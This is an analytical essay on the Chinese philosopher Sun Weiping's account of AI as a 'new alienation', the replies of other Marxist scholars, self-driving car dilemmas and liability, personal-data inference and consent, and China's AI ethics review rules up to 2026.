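# Sun Weiping on the ethical conflicts AI causes and how to regulate them

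## Who Sun Weiping is and why he thinks AI needs ethical limits

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University who writes about values and about how artificial intelligence affects people and society. He mainly argues that AI produces a "new alienation" (新异化), in which people build AI and it then becomes an outside force that dominates them. If he is right, better engineering alone will not be enough, and AI needs guidance and limits from outside. Several other Marxist philosophers in China agree that AI can harm people but blame the economic system that puts it to use.

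An *ethical conflict* (伦理冲突) is a clash between accepted moral norms and what an AI system does or makes possible. The system can also bring two norms into conflict, as when a driverless car can protect its passenger only by endangering a pedestrian. *Ethical regulation* (伦理规制) means guiding and limiting AI research and use through moral principles and the institutions that apply them. It is broader than law, since a review committee can reject a project that no statute forbids.

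### Career and writings

The School of Marxism at Chongqing University, which hosted a guest lecture by Sun in April 2024, introduced him in *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024) as a Distinguished Weichang Scholar Professor at Shanghai University and a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He was previously chief editor of the journal *World Philosophy* and a deputy director of the philosophy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He works on axiology (the theory of value) and the "philosophy of intelligence", and has published 15 monographs. He is also vice president of the Chinese Association for Dialectical Materialism, so he approaches AI as a Marxist philosopher of value.

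His writings on the subject since 2020 include:

- 2020: 人工智能与人的"新异化" ("Artificial intelligence and the 'new alienation' of human beings"), in the journal 中国社会科学, which puts forward the new alienation thesis.
- 2022: *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, a paper in English on the same thesis, in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*.
- 2023: 智能时代的新型人机关系及其构建, on new relations between humans and machines and how to build them. Shanghai University's School of Marxism, in *半月志* (2023), its fortnightly newsletter, dates the article to 15 May.
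- 2024: *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会*, which argues that the "intelligent society" is a new type of society, on a level with agricultural and industrial society.
- 2025: 智能时代的社会基本矛盾与社会发展动力, on the basic contradiction of society in the intelligent age and the forces that drive its development, which the school's *半月志* (2025) lists in the third issue of 中国社会科学 for that year.

The 2024 article defines the *intelligent society* (智能社会), a concept that his other articles depend on. Sun describes it as the product of information and intelligent technologies spreading through the economy, politics, culture and social life, under an "intelligentist paradigm" that reshapes all of them. Unlike hunting-and-fishing, agricultural and industrial society, he says, it is digital, virtual and intelligent, and humans and machines work together or even merge. He sees older labels such as "post-industrial society" and "network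 society" as attempts to describe the same change.

Sun classifies societies here by their technology. Marxists more often classify them by who owns the means of production, as feudal, capitalist or socialist. China and the United States differ in that respect, but in Sun's classification both are becoming intelligent societies. He can accept that ownership matters, since a society can have both a technological form and an economic form. But if a danger belongs to the intelligent society as such, socialist countries face it too, and this is roughly where his critics disagree with him.

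### Alienation in Marx

Karl Marx used the word "alienation" for a relation between people and what they make. In everyday English it means a feeling of not belonging, but a worker can be alienated in Marx's sense and still be cheerful. A weaver in a nineteenth-century mill, for example, makes cloth, but the mill's owner owns both the cloth and the loom. The owner sells the cloth, buys better looms with the proceeds, and then needs fewer weavers. The harder the weaver works, the stronger the owner's bargaining position becomes.

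In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx described four losses that workers suffer. They lose their product, which someone else owns. They lose the work itself, because they do it under orders and only to stay alive. They lose what he called their species-being (类本质 in Chinese), the human capacity to make things freely, consciously and together with others. And they lose one another, because they meet as competitors or as boss and worker.

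Some Chinese Marxists see AI as a continuation of the same history. Xiao Feng (2021), in *从机器悖论到智能悖论*, distinguishes the "machine paradox" of the industrial age from the "intelligence paradox" of the present. Capital once used machines to take possession of natural forces. Now, Xiao argues, it uses intelligent technology to take possession of scientific power and data as well, and exploitation becomes more pervasive and harder to see.

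But Marx also had a more hopeful view of machines. In notebooks from the late 1850s, he imagined production so automatic that the worker merely stands beside it. He thought that if this production were freed from capital, everyone would have time for art and science. So a reader of Marx can see a factory without workers as either the worst form of alienation or the beginning of its end.

### The new alienation thesis

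Sun looks first at the danger of AI. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, he describes AI as a revolutionary and overwhelming technology that has not yet matured. While it reshapes people and society, it also "splits into its own opposites" and becomes "a new external alien force". This follows Marx's pattern, in which something people made to extend their powers ends up working against them. For Marx, the alien force was capital, with the machine as its instrument, whereas in Sun's abstract it is the technical system.

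Sun argues that intelligent technology dominates people because they depend on it. It is the basic technical support of the whole society, so hardly anyone can live outside it, and people become "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed system. The domination may be overt or covert. A courier can see that an app sets the route and the deadline, but a loan applicant may never find out that a program moved the request to the bottom of the pile.

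A system can constrain everyone inside it without anyone intending the result. Capital, as Marx described it, has no intentions, yet a mill owner who doubled wages out of kindness would soon lose the mill to a rival. Software has no intentions either, unlike a slave's master, but that is a stronger objection to the word "slave" than to the idea. Still, someone sets up the courier's app and someone can change it, and Sun doesn't say who in his summary of the thesis.

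Sun next argues that as intelligent systems keep replacing human labour, the people he calls the "digital poor" gradually lose both the opportunities and the value that labour gave them. They are then shut out of the global economic and social system, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd". They lose their income and also the place in the world that comes from doing something others need. A government could in principle replace the income, but money does not restore that place.

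Sun went further into this in the Chongqing lecture, where he argued that intelligent systems advance by quite different rules from those of human evolution and human labour capacity, according to the School of Marxism's report, *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024). He said such systems already create as primary agents in fields such as poetry and music. In his view, automation in manufacturing and industrial upgrading will inevitably bring a surge in structural unemployment (joblessness that lasts because the available jobs no longer suit the people looking for them). The report gives no figures to support such a strong forecast.

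The report also describes some of the people at risk as "less exploitable". Mill owners exploited weavers but also needed them, which is why a strike could hurt. People whom no employer finds worth exploiting can't apply pressure by withholding their work. Marx wrote about the unemployed mainly as a reserve that employers could draw on and that kept wages down. Workers who won't be rehired even in a boom are worse off than that reserve, so Sun's use of "new" seems justified here.

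Sun also writes that the rapid development of intelligent robots has blurred the line between human and machine and shaken the standing of human beings as conscious agents, so that "What is man?" becomes a practical question again. This is less obviously alienation in Marx's sense, because nobody takes anything from a worker when a robot holds a conversation. The link is probably Marx's idea of species-being. If free and conscious making defines humans, a machine that seems to do the same unsettles the definition. The blurred line also matters for ethics, because holding someone answerable for harm requires knowing which beings can act on moral reasons.

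Although his diagnosis is dark, Sun wants humans and intelligent machines to develop together in an "ecological system", and he does not propose halting AI or tightly confining it. He asks for new theories of alienation and for work on building an ideal society and on "the evolution of man himself". His goal is human liberty and all-round, free development, which is how Marx described life under communism. In the lecture he made more concrete proposals, calling for respect for the value and rights of labour and for education reform so that people can keep up with the change and work alongside machines.

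Sun's thesis gives a reason to regulate AI, and to do so early. If a technology is immature but everything else is coming to depend on it, society has limited time to shape it, because it gets harder to change once people rely on it. This inference goes a step beyond Sun's abstract, but it is the most direct argument from his diagnosis to ethical limits. The thesis offers little guidance on how to regulate, since an official could not use "develop together" to decide which system to approve.

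### Wang Shuixing's reply

The most direct challenge to Sun came from Wang Shuixing (王水兴), a professor of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"*, Wang (2022) concludes that AI is a "new confirmation" (新确证) of the human essence, not a "new alienation" of human beings. The article appeared in the second 2022 issue of 马克思主义研究, before Sun's English paper came out that June, so Wang was challenging Sun's 2020 Chinese article.

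Wang cites Sun by name only in two footnotes. In the first, Wang lists the new alienation thesis as "doomsday" talk about AI, alongside Ray Kurzweil's singularity and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's "useless class". In the second, Wang is conceding that AI may cause a new alienation, but only as an "episode" in history's advance. Wang never goes through Sun's argument step by step, and listing it with those other ideas is a little unfair to Sun. Sun's English abstract and Wang's argument both end with human freedom.

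The term "confirmation" also comes from the young Marx. People confirm what they are by making things in which they can recognise their own powers, and Wang counts AI among such things. He then considers Marx's several descriptions of the human essence. If the essence is labour, AI changes only its form, with machines taking over the dull and heavy tasks while people keep those that call for intuition, feeling, imagination and taste. If the essence is the whole of a person's social relations, technology enriches it, as when a smartphone lets its owner reach far more people and places than before. Networks also connect scattered populations, so that humanity actually begins to live as one species.

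The labour argument is the weakest of these. It assumes that creative work stays with humans, which Wang supports by quoting a claim that AI creates nothing new and only does what people already know how to do. That claim was debatable in 2022 and is untenable now. Sun's examples, poetry and music, directly challenge it. Wang also counts gig and platform work among the new forms of freer labour, which is hard to reconcile with a later passage in the same article about AI making exploitation more hidden.

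Wang's argument is stronger on where the harm comes from. He argues that the social system determines whether a machine that does someone's job affirms or negates that person. Under capital the machine makes the worker superfluous, but where labour comes first it gives the worker free hours. Wang therefore writes that it would be more accurate to say that capital alienates people than that AI does. Marx had written that the hand mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam mill society with the industrial capitalist. Wang adds that the "smart mill" will give socialism and communism. In his view, AI will end wage labour and the class that lives off it, and humanity will survive.

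Wang's prediction is bolder than anything Sun writes, but Wang immediately qualifies it. Wang argues that AI will not end alienation by itself. People must change the institutions that apply it, and only productive forces under common control will free everyone. Until then, alienation will persist throughout the transition from capitalism to communism, and governments must steer AI in a socialist direction. Wang is the optimist in this dispute but still wants a good deal of regulation, and also wants society to prepare its morals, laws, labour system and schools for AI.

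### Limits on the technology, or a change of owner

Other writers side with Wang on ownership. *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (Liu Haijun, 2021), which Wang lists as a reference, traces unemployment and widening inequality to private ownership, because it separates workers from the means of production. Liu sees public ownership as the only solution. Yuan Wei, in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, argues that AI is human power in the form of an object and cannot engage in practice, the purposeful activity by which people change their world. Yuan concludes that AI will never rule people and that its benefits and risks depend on the mode of production.

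This side better explains what happens to the digital poor. Suppose a warehouse buys robots that do half the work. With the same robots, the owner can dismiss half the staff or let everyone work half the hours for the same pay. In his abstract, Sun links replacement to exclusion with a "hence", but the warehouse example shows that exclusion also depends on somebody's decision.

Sun's account deals better with harms that remain whoever owns the AI. Patients ranked by a program their doctors cannot question are in much the same position in a public hospital as in a private one. Dependence on systems that nobody can switch off and doubts about what sets humans apart from machines would also remain under public ownership. Covert domination could even get worse if the public body that runs a system also hears the complaints about it. Wang's framework offers little on such cases beyond the assurance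 that people who can create AI can also create institutions to govern it. That is true, but they may not do so in time.

More recently, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) draw on both sides, arguing in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* that AI provides the technical means to liberate labour but also creates new kinds of alienated labour. They think open-source communities, where programmers share their work, offer some resistance to capital's monopoly on knowledge but cannot break its control of the technology. They look instead to China's socialist system and its "people-centred" orientation.

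The two diagnoses lead to different kinds of regulation. If the problem lies in the technical system, rules should specify what the system may decide, what it must disclose, and when a person must be able to overrule it. These rules should bind a ministry as strictly as a company. If the problem lies in ownership, such rules don't address the cause, and effective measures would settle who controls the data and who gets the gains from automation. A government can do both, and Wang's acceptance of governance during the transition leaves room for this. But Wang's argument, unlike Sun's, gives a socialist state a reason to regulate its own systems less strictly than a private firm's.

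## Self-driving cars and personal data: two cases of ethical conflict

Sun is most specific about these conflicts in "Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Principles", his chapter of *Reconstructing Our Orders* (2018), which Jin edited. He describes a self-driving car that cannot avoid putting someone at risk, and AI systems that need more personal data than people may want to give. He raises good questions about both cases but answers few of them.

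### What the car should do

Sun expects self-driving vehicles to save lives, reduce traffic jams and make life easier for old and disabled people who cannot drive. But he also imagines a pregnant woman walking into the road in front of a fast-moving driverless coach full of passengers. The coach may overturn and injure the passengers if it brakes hard, or hit the woman if it keeps going. A human driver would act on instinct. Sun supposes that nobody has written a program for this event, so the system has to work by analogy with similar cases in its database. If it finds none, it picks a course at random.

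Leaving the car's response to chance is still a decision by the manufacturer. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, argue that manufacturers have to program the response in advance and tell regulators and users what it is. Manufacturers would then have to choose a rule, and scholars have proposed putting the passenger first, putting the pedestrian first, or choosing at random.

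According to Hou's (2022) survey of the Chinese debate, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu uses the Confucian virtue of loyalty to one's role to argue that a self-driving car should put its passengers first. The car's role is to carry them safely, so it should not drive into a tree to save people outside, even several of them. JeeLoo Liu adds that the public may admire a car that would sacrifice its passengers but probably won't buy one. Wu Tongli replies that a child or a pregnant woman in the road may have a stronger claim to protection.

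Chen and Liu side with the pedestrian on legal grounds. An operator owes its passengers care under the contract of carriage, but that duty covers only what the operator can properly do and does not permit it to kill someone outside the vehicle. On this view, Sun's coach should brake. The argument is harder to apply to another case they discuss, in which a child blocks the mouth of a tunnel and the car must either hit the child or steer into the wall, because steering into the wall kills the person in the car about as directly as driving on kills the child.

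They also want a human being to make the final decision, and borrow the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. Suppose the passenger is the pedestrian's father and would rather die than hit his son. A car that always protects the passenger would overrule him. They therefore argue that software should act only after passengers and operators have exhausted every means of intervening. But they are writing about highly automated cars, in which nobody needs to watch the road, and a dozing passenger can't take over in the second before a crash. They compare the decision to a death sentence, which Chinese courts review because nobody can undo it, but a court has time for a review. In practice, the outcome would nearly always depend on the rule in the software.

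Li Dashan, of Shanghai University's School of Marxism, doubts that cars need such a rule. In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, Li argues that a car should be an expert driver, which requires it to follow traffic law and similar "first-order" rules. Li thinks that programming it with a "higher-order" theory such as utilitarianism (choosing whatever does the most good overall) would make it a worse driver. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, Luo and Mei reply that rules about law and safety aren't moral algorithms. They think that cars need real ones to reduce losses and make clear who is liable, and that the government should impose a single standard on the industry.

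Li has the stronger argument about Sun's coach example. A coach that can't stop for someone in the road without overturning was probably going too fast, and ordinary speed rules cover that. But no speed limit removes every such case, and "brake and stay in lane" also puts the risk on some people rather than others. A common standard would at least stop manufacturers from competing to protect their customers by putting everyone else on the street at greater risk.

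### Who answers for a crash

Sun treats blame as a separate question. He asks whether the system's designer, the vehicle's owner or the vehicle itself is responsible when a driverless vehicle kills or injures someone. He mentions the crash of 7 May 2016 in Florida, when a Tesla in its automated mode hit a lorry, and notes that the American road safety regulator did not blame the system. He says the lorry driver died, but the person killed was the Tesla's driver. The error matters a little because the Tesla's driver was supposed to be supervising the car.

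With more automation, there may be no such person. Chen and Liu explain that China's national standard has six levels of automation. At level 2, a human still has to be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system does all the driving under the conditions its makers designed it for.

In a hypothetical level 4 crash, a driverless taxi turns left at dusk and hits a man pushing a bicycle piled with cardboard, because its software classified him as a heap of rubbish until it was too late to stop. Engineers could have expected this general kind of trouble. Chen and Liu cite a comparison of accidents in which self-driving vehicles did better than human drivers in rear-end collisions, but had 5.25 times the human accident rate at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times the rate when turning.

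| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Software designer | How certain the program must be before the car brakes | That some objects would confuse the program at dusk, but not which |
| Manufacturer | The cameras, and the decision to sell | That the cameras would work less well in poor light |
| Data supplier | The street scenes used for training | That loaded bicycles were rare in them, if anyone counted |
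| Owner (a taxi company) | Where and when the taxi runs, cleaning, updates | Something about dusk, but little about the software |
| Passenger | The destination | Nothing useful |

Now suppose the designer ran the usual tests, the cameras met the standard, the supplier delivered what the contract asked for, and the taxi company installed every update. Everyone except the passenger contributed to the death, but no one was careless. *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article from Shanghai University's philosophy department, calls such a situation a "responsibility gap".

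The law narrows the gap. In their chapter on law in Jin's volume, Sun's colleagues treat an intelligent robot as a product. Its producer is strictly liable, so it must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every care, while a seller pays only if it was at fault. The dead man's family can therefore sue the manufacturer, which can then seek compensation from the designer or the data supplier. The family still has to show a defect, which the chapter defines as an unreasonable danger to life or property. If the taxi crashes less often than human drivers do, the manufacturer can argue that an occasional mistake doesn't make it unreasonably dangerous. The chapter also reports a European proposal for compulsory insurance, which would compensate the family but wouldn't settle whose conduct has to change.

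Duan Weiwen, another of the philosophers in Hou's survey, suggests separating responsibility for designing a system from responsibility for controlling it. This helps in the taxi case, where the company is responsible for sending the car out at dusk and the firms that built it are responsible for how it recognises people. Luo and Mei add that the more intelligent the car, the earlier liability attaches. In the invented crash, every decision that mattered came before the journey began. They deny that this burdens software suppliers with a kind of "original sin", and they are right, because a supplier can be held responsible for only its own decisions.

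### Could the car itself be responsible?

Sun's list of candidates includes the vehicle. But in the same chapter he describes moral subjects as persons who have rights and responsibilities, are conscious of their obligations and can act on them. The taxi does not meet this description. Sun writes that AI does not yet qualify as "a full ethical subject" and that whether it ever will is controversial.

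Sun has since become somewhat more open to the idea of robots having rights. In *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, Sun (2024) argues that robots may come to claim rights that people have kept for themselves, and that they should then accept the responsibilities that go with those rights. This argument does not yet apply to self-driving taxis, which claim no rights.

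Dai Yibin, who wrote an article with Sun in 2018 on AI's status as a subject, took a firmer position alone in 2020. According to Hou, Dai concluded that AI cannot be a moral subject because it cannot have mental states, but that it might still be a moral patient, a being to which people owe something. An example is a care robot that can talk to the old person it looks after. Duan calls AI a "pseudo-subject" that only imitates what subjects do. In *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Bai and Xiong (2025) also deny that systems that generate text and images are subjects, and hold that only humans can bear moral and legal responsibility. Wu disagrees and argues that a system that can judge a situation for itself and adjust its rules to fit has real autonomy and deserves recognition as a moral subject.

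Wu may be right about autonomy, but the family of the man with the bicycle needs someone who can pay, and as the law chapter in Jin's volume points out, a robot cannot own property. A government could give the taxi its own fund, but the money would come from the manufacturer or the taxi company. That company might then claim to owe nothing more, so blaming the car would mostly protect the people who make and run it.

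Sun also worries about robots at home. He repeats a forecast that by 2050 nobody will be able to tell humanoid robots from people. He asks what will happen to families when a robot can be someone's nanny, lover or child, and whether the law should recognise a marriage to one. His best example comes from the film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system and finds out that it loves many of its other users too. A robot partner might not share its owner's idea of what a couple is. Sun warns that such ties could upset the existing ethics of the family, but goes no further.

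### Spreading responsibility over a network

In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) argue against looking for a single culprit and describe AI as passing through three stages. Today's specialised systems are instruments that carry out moral choices scripted by their designers, and humans bear all the responsibility. More general systems become partners that share responsibility with people. A superintelligent system would be a "quasi-subject", to which human ethics might no longer apply.

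Luo and Li see early signs of this last stage in Hangzhou's City Brain, which adjusts traffic lights to live traffic. That is a poor example, since a program that retimes traffic lights is nowhere near superintelligence. They concede that present systems are far from being moral subjects. Their proposal depends on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that technology shapes what people notice and do, so it doesn't need the quasi-subject. The name "Autopilot", for instance, encourages drivers to trust the car, and their attention drifts after long use. When a crash follows, Tesla points out that the system is only level 2. The driver and the company each have a defence, and responsibility is spread between them.

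Luo and Li therefore spread responsibility across a network of designers, users, technical systems and the social environment, throughout the product's life. Designers should study beforehand how a product will change people's behaviour. Users should stay critical and report faults, auditors should inspect systems regularly, and engineers should make it possible to understand and intervene in a system's decisions.

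All this would have helped before the taxi crash, because the data supplier might have counted the loaded bicycles and the taxi company might have reported near misses at dusk. After the crash, it spreads responsibility too thinly. The family can't claim compensation from the social environment, and Luo and Li offer no way to weigh the designer's share against the company's, leaving the boundaries of liability to legislation. *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* has a similar difficulty, because it assigns responsibility to every party connected with the machine, and the family can't recover any share that goes to the machine itself. Sharing responsibility could work if each duty had a named holder and one party, probably the manufacturer, had to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the others.

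### Personal data and the limits of consent

Sun describes privacy as a person's right to keep their private life and information from others, and to decide who may know how much about them. AI threatens privacy because it depends on data. Sun writes in Jin's volume that life in the intelligent age is becoming fully recorded. Systems gather people's health, education, addresses and family ties, and airport scanners show the shape of their bodies. Much of this data is stored in the cloud, where attackers can reach it fairly easily.

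Apart from the danger of theft, Sun points out that AI can combine large amounts of scattered, apparently unrelated data to infer someone's character, habits and interests, and even secrets such as an old illness or a criminal record. He gives no worked example, but suppose a man's transport card shows that he gets off at the same stop at seven every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and travels home around noon. His supermarket account shows that he has stopped buying bananas, oranges and potatoes, and his phone counts hardly any steps on those three afternoons. None of these records contains medical information, and each could have another explanation. But together they fit dialysis, which commonly takes about four hours three times a week, leaves many patients tired and requires a low-potassium diet. An employer that bought the records could guess that his kidneys have failed and turn him down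 for a job. It could reject him even if the guess were wrong and he was only keeping his mother company at the hospital.

He had agreed to all of this data collection. The transport company needed his journeys to work out fares, the supermarket needed his orders, and he wanted to know how far he walked. *Informed consent* (知情同意) means agreeing freely and understanding what the agreement covers. When he agreed, nobody had yet thought of making the inference, so he couldn't have understood it.

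Sun wants anyone who uses personal data to get consent first, and to stop at once and ask again if the work endangers the person or has consequences nobody could predict. Asking again is a sensible addition, but it works only when the data user notices the harm and admits it. The employer in the example has no reason to tell the man why it rejected him. Sun also mentions encryption, which protects data from thieves but not from a supermarket that is allowed to read its own records. Consent must also be given freely, but if hardly anyone can live outside the technical system, as Sun's new alienation thesis holds, someone who refuses the terms of a transport card may have to walk to work.

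Sun is ambivalent about this recording. Earlier in the same chapter, he welcomes a society in which people's every move is "almost under the 'spotlight'", because public opinion can then press them to behave well. In discussing privacy, he writes that intelligent systems should keep personal information absolutely confidential, but also that they should record people's behaviour in detail for moral judgement and as evidence in court. He sees that these demands conflict and does not resolve them. The same conflict arises with the taxi, because the recording that could show why it failed to brake also shows who was in the back seat, where they were going and who was with them. An operator could keep such recordings sealed until there is a crash and then open them only to investigators, but someone other than the operator would have to control access.

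## Ethical norms and ethics review in China

In his 2018 chapter, Sun proposes five principles for deciding questions such as who may open a taxi's recordings and whether the taxi should be on the road at all. He also proposes a commission to apply the principles. China has since made ethics review compulsory for AI research and development that carries ethical risks, and its rules resemble his proposals in several respects.

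### Sun's five principles

In Jin's volume, Sun argues that being able to do something with AI is no reason to do it, and he rejects the idea that science has nothing to do with values. He wants public discussion and a democratic decision before research goes ahead if it could put people in serious danger or if nobody can predict its results. But he doesn't want to give up AI because of its risks, and he compares doing so to throwing away an apple because it has a core.

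His five principles are:

- **Putting people first.** Developers must build machines that serve human needs, obey human commands and never deliberately harm anyone. A machine must not stand by when someone is in danger. Sun would ban research that threatens human survival and censure the people in charge of it.
- **Impartiality.** Everyone should have a fair chance to use AI, and as many people as possible should share the benefits. Much of this would fall to governments, since it includes social security and help for poorer regions and for people with little education.
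- **Transparency.** Researchers and designers should work under the supervision of regulators, an ethics commission and the public. If a system does serious damage, its designer and user must report it to the regulator at once.
- **Informed consent.** Anyone who collects or uses data about people or companies must ask them first.
- **Obligation.** Those who research, develop, use and manage AI must have defined duties, try to foresee harm and put it right. Scientists have a special duty, because their work shapes how machines behave.

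Sun also wants programmers to build basic human values into AI, and to give superintelligent robots a device that destroys them if they accept malicious orders. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can write human values into a machine. People disagree about values, change them over time and learn many of them, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, only by dealing with others. Language models now pick up far more of this unwritten knowledge than Xia allows for, but people still disagree about values, so programmers would have to choose whose to use.

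The principles can also conflict. Suppose an old woman has told her care robot never to share her health data. Her speech then becomes slurred, a possible sign of a stroke, and she tells the robot not to call anyone. If consent takes priority, the robot tells no one. If it must not stand by while she is in danger, it calls an ambulance, but the same principle also requires it to obey her.

Sun doesn't rank his principles for such cases. Shortly before listing them, he describes a set of rules that are ranked, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot obeys people only if nobody comes to harm as a result. He tells scientists to carry out the people-first principle resolutely, so perhaps he means it to prevail. That wouldn't settle the woman's case, since letting her make her own decisions also puts her first. A doctor would want to know whether the stroke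 had already affected her judgement, and none of the five principles covers that.

### An ethics commission and other measures

Sun leaves hard cases to an "Ethical Commission" of AI scientists, engineers and experts in fields such as ethics, law and economics. It would assess development programmes and advanced research, and discuss ethical conflicts that arise when people use AI. Members would try to reach consensus and decide by majority. On important matters the commission could delay a vote or use a veto, and anyone who thought a decision wrong could appeal. Sun doesn't explain who would appoint the members, or how a veto fits with majority rule.

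Sun relies partly on conscience, and wants officials, engineers and users to become more aware of their moral duties. He also wants technical, economic and legal penalties for people who violate moral principles, and free training for those who lose their jobs. He cites a European roadmap for robot ethics, a South Korean charter and Google's ethics commission as international examples.

Others in China proposed similar measures. In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021) recommend ethics committees, education, legislation and international cooperation, and count more than 40 sets of AI ethics principles worldwide. They note that the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for an ethical framework for AI in 2017, a year before Sun's chapter appeared. Similarities between his proposals and the official rules are therefore not evidence that he influenced them.

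### The official rules and their legal force

A national expert committee published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021 as "ethical guidance" for people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. It has six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility and raise ethical literacy. These reflect four of Sun's concerns, but neither transparency nor consent is a separate requirement.

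Local rules have given the norms some practical force. When Chongqing's science bureau issued its guidelines for ethics review in December 2024, it listed the norms among its legal and policy bases. It also cited the 2022 opinions on science and technology ethics, a policy document from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council.

Ten bodies, led by the science ministry, then issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* in September 2023. The measures cover science and technology generally, including research on human participants.

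Rules specifically for AI came next. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments released a draft for comment, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Ten departments issued the final version, the *Measures for AI Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, on 20 March 2026, and it took effect the same day. The ministry announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

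| Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms for AI (2021) | National expert committee on AI governance | Guidance |
| Opinions on science and technology ethics (2022) | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Policy for officials and institutions to carry out |
| General ethics review measures (2023) | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Binding on institutions within their scope |
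| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Industry ministry and nine other departments | Binding on institutions within their scope, with penalties under other laws |

Rules labeled "trial" (试行) may be revised, but institutions must comply with them in the meantime. The 2026 measures set no fines of their own and refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty for skipping a review depends on which of those laws the company has broken.

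Sun's idea of impartiality is broader than the fairness that committees now have to consider. They check how developers chose the training data and whether the system discriminates against people or exploits workers. A driverless taxi could meet these standards and still put thousands of drivers out of work. Sun would want to know who retrains them. A committee could, but doesn't have to, raise this under "human well-being", where it weighs a project's social value and risks. The education that the 2026 measures promote also differs from Sun's, since it is mainly for ethics specialists and the general public.

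### A self-driving taxi under review

A private company developing level 4 software for driverless taxis, for example, now has to follow the 2023 procedure as adapted to AI by the 2026 measures. The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no committee or its committee can't handle the review. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules.

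At least five committee members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Besides well-being and fairness, they consider whether people can control the system, whether it is transparent and protects privacy, and whether records make responsibility traceable. They have 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and can extend this in complicated cases. The company can appeal to the same committee within three working days.

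Even after approval, the taxi needs a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three kinds of project that require one:

- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

Driverless taxis belong to the last group. The measures waive the second review for some services that already need official registration or approval on ethical grounds, but driverless cars are not among their examples, which are recommendation algorithms and generated content.

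A private company applies to the provincial authorities for this review, while a state company under central control applies to the relevant ministry. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the committee followed the rules and reached a reasonable opinion. The 2026 measures don't require them to test the car. The committee then makes the final decision in light of the experts' opinion.

The committee must check on the project again, generally at least every six months, and can suspend or stop it. If the risks change substantially, the company has to go through both reviews again. Two committee members are enough to review a small change that doesn't worsen the balance of risk and benefit. Car software changes often, so it matters who decides that an update is small. The project leader, who has to report changes in risk, will usually be the first to judge.

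Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up checks better than the initial decision, which a company's own committee can make.

A competent committee can learn a good deal from the documents by asking how many loaded bicycles appear in the training scenes, how the car performed at dusk and whether a passenger can stop it. It can also question design choices. Zhang, Zhang and Tan blame one such choice for the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. They write that Uber had decided the car should ignore obstacles it classified as things like leaves or plastic bags, to give passengers a smoother ride. Someone who asked what the car was designed to ignore might have discovered this before the crash.

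But the committee depends heavily on what the company gives it, and test results can't show how the car will behave in every untested situation. The official criteria also don't settle whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, so two committees could follow the procedure correctly and approve cars with opposite rules.

Hospital ethics committees have similar difficulties with medical AI. In interviews that Zhang Fan (2026) published as *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says that committees vary widely in competence and should bring in independent advisers when no member knows the technology. Liu Yao, who manages research at a hospital in Anhui, thinks AI can help with the paperwork, for example by detecting that the planned number of patients is 20 in one document and 200 in another. People would still have to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and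 sometimes visit the site to check whether researchers are following the approved plan.

The government is still building this expertise. In May 2026 it launched a pilot programme in provinces with national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Ethics washing

A company can also adopt principles mainly to look responsible. Yang Jin and Du Yanyong call this "ethics washing" (伦理漂洗) in an article in the same journal issue as Xia's. They describe the motive as hypocritical and the result as false. For example, a firm might publish good principles without changing its products.

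Before AI ethics review became compulsory in China, there was already reason to doubt companies' ethical commitments. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that few companies had turned their principles into procedures. The facial recognition company Megvii had an ethics committee, but one of its listed foreign members said he had never joined. Companies also made ethical pledges while selling the police tools for facial recognition and for analysing ethnic minorities.

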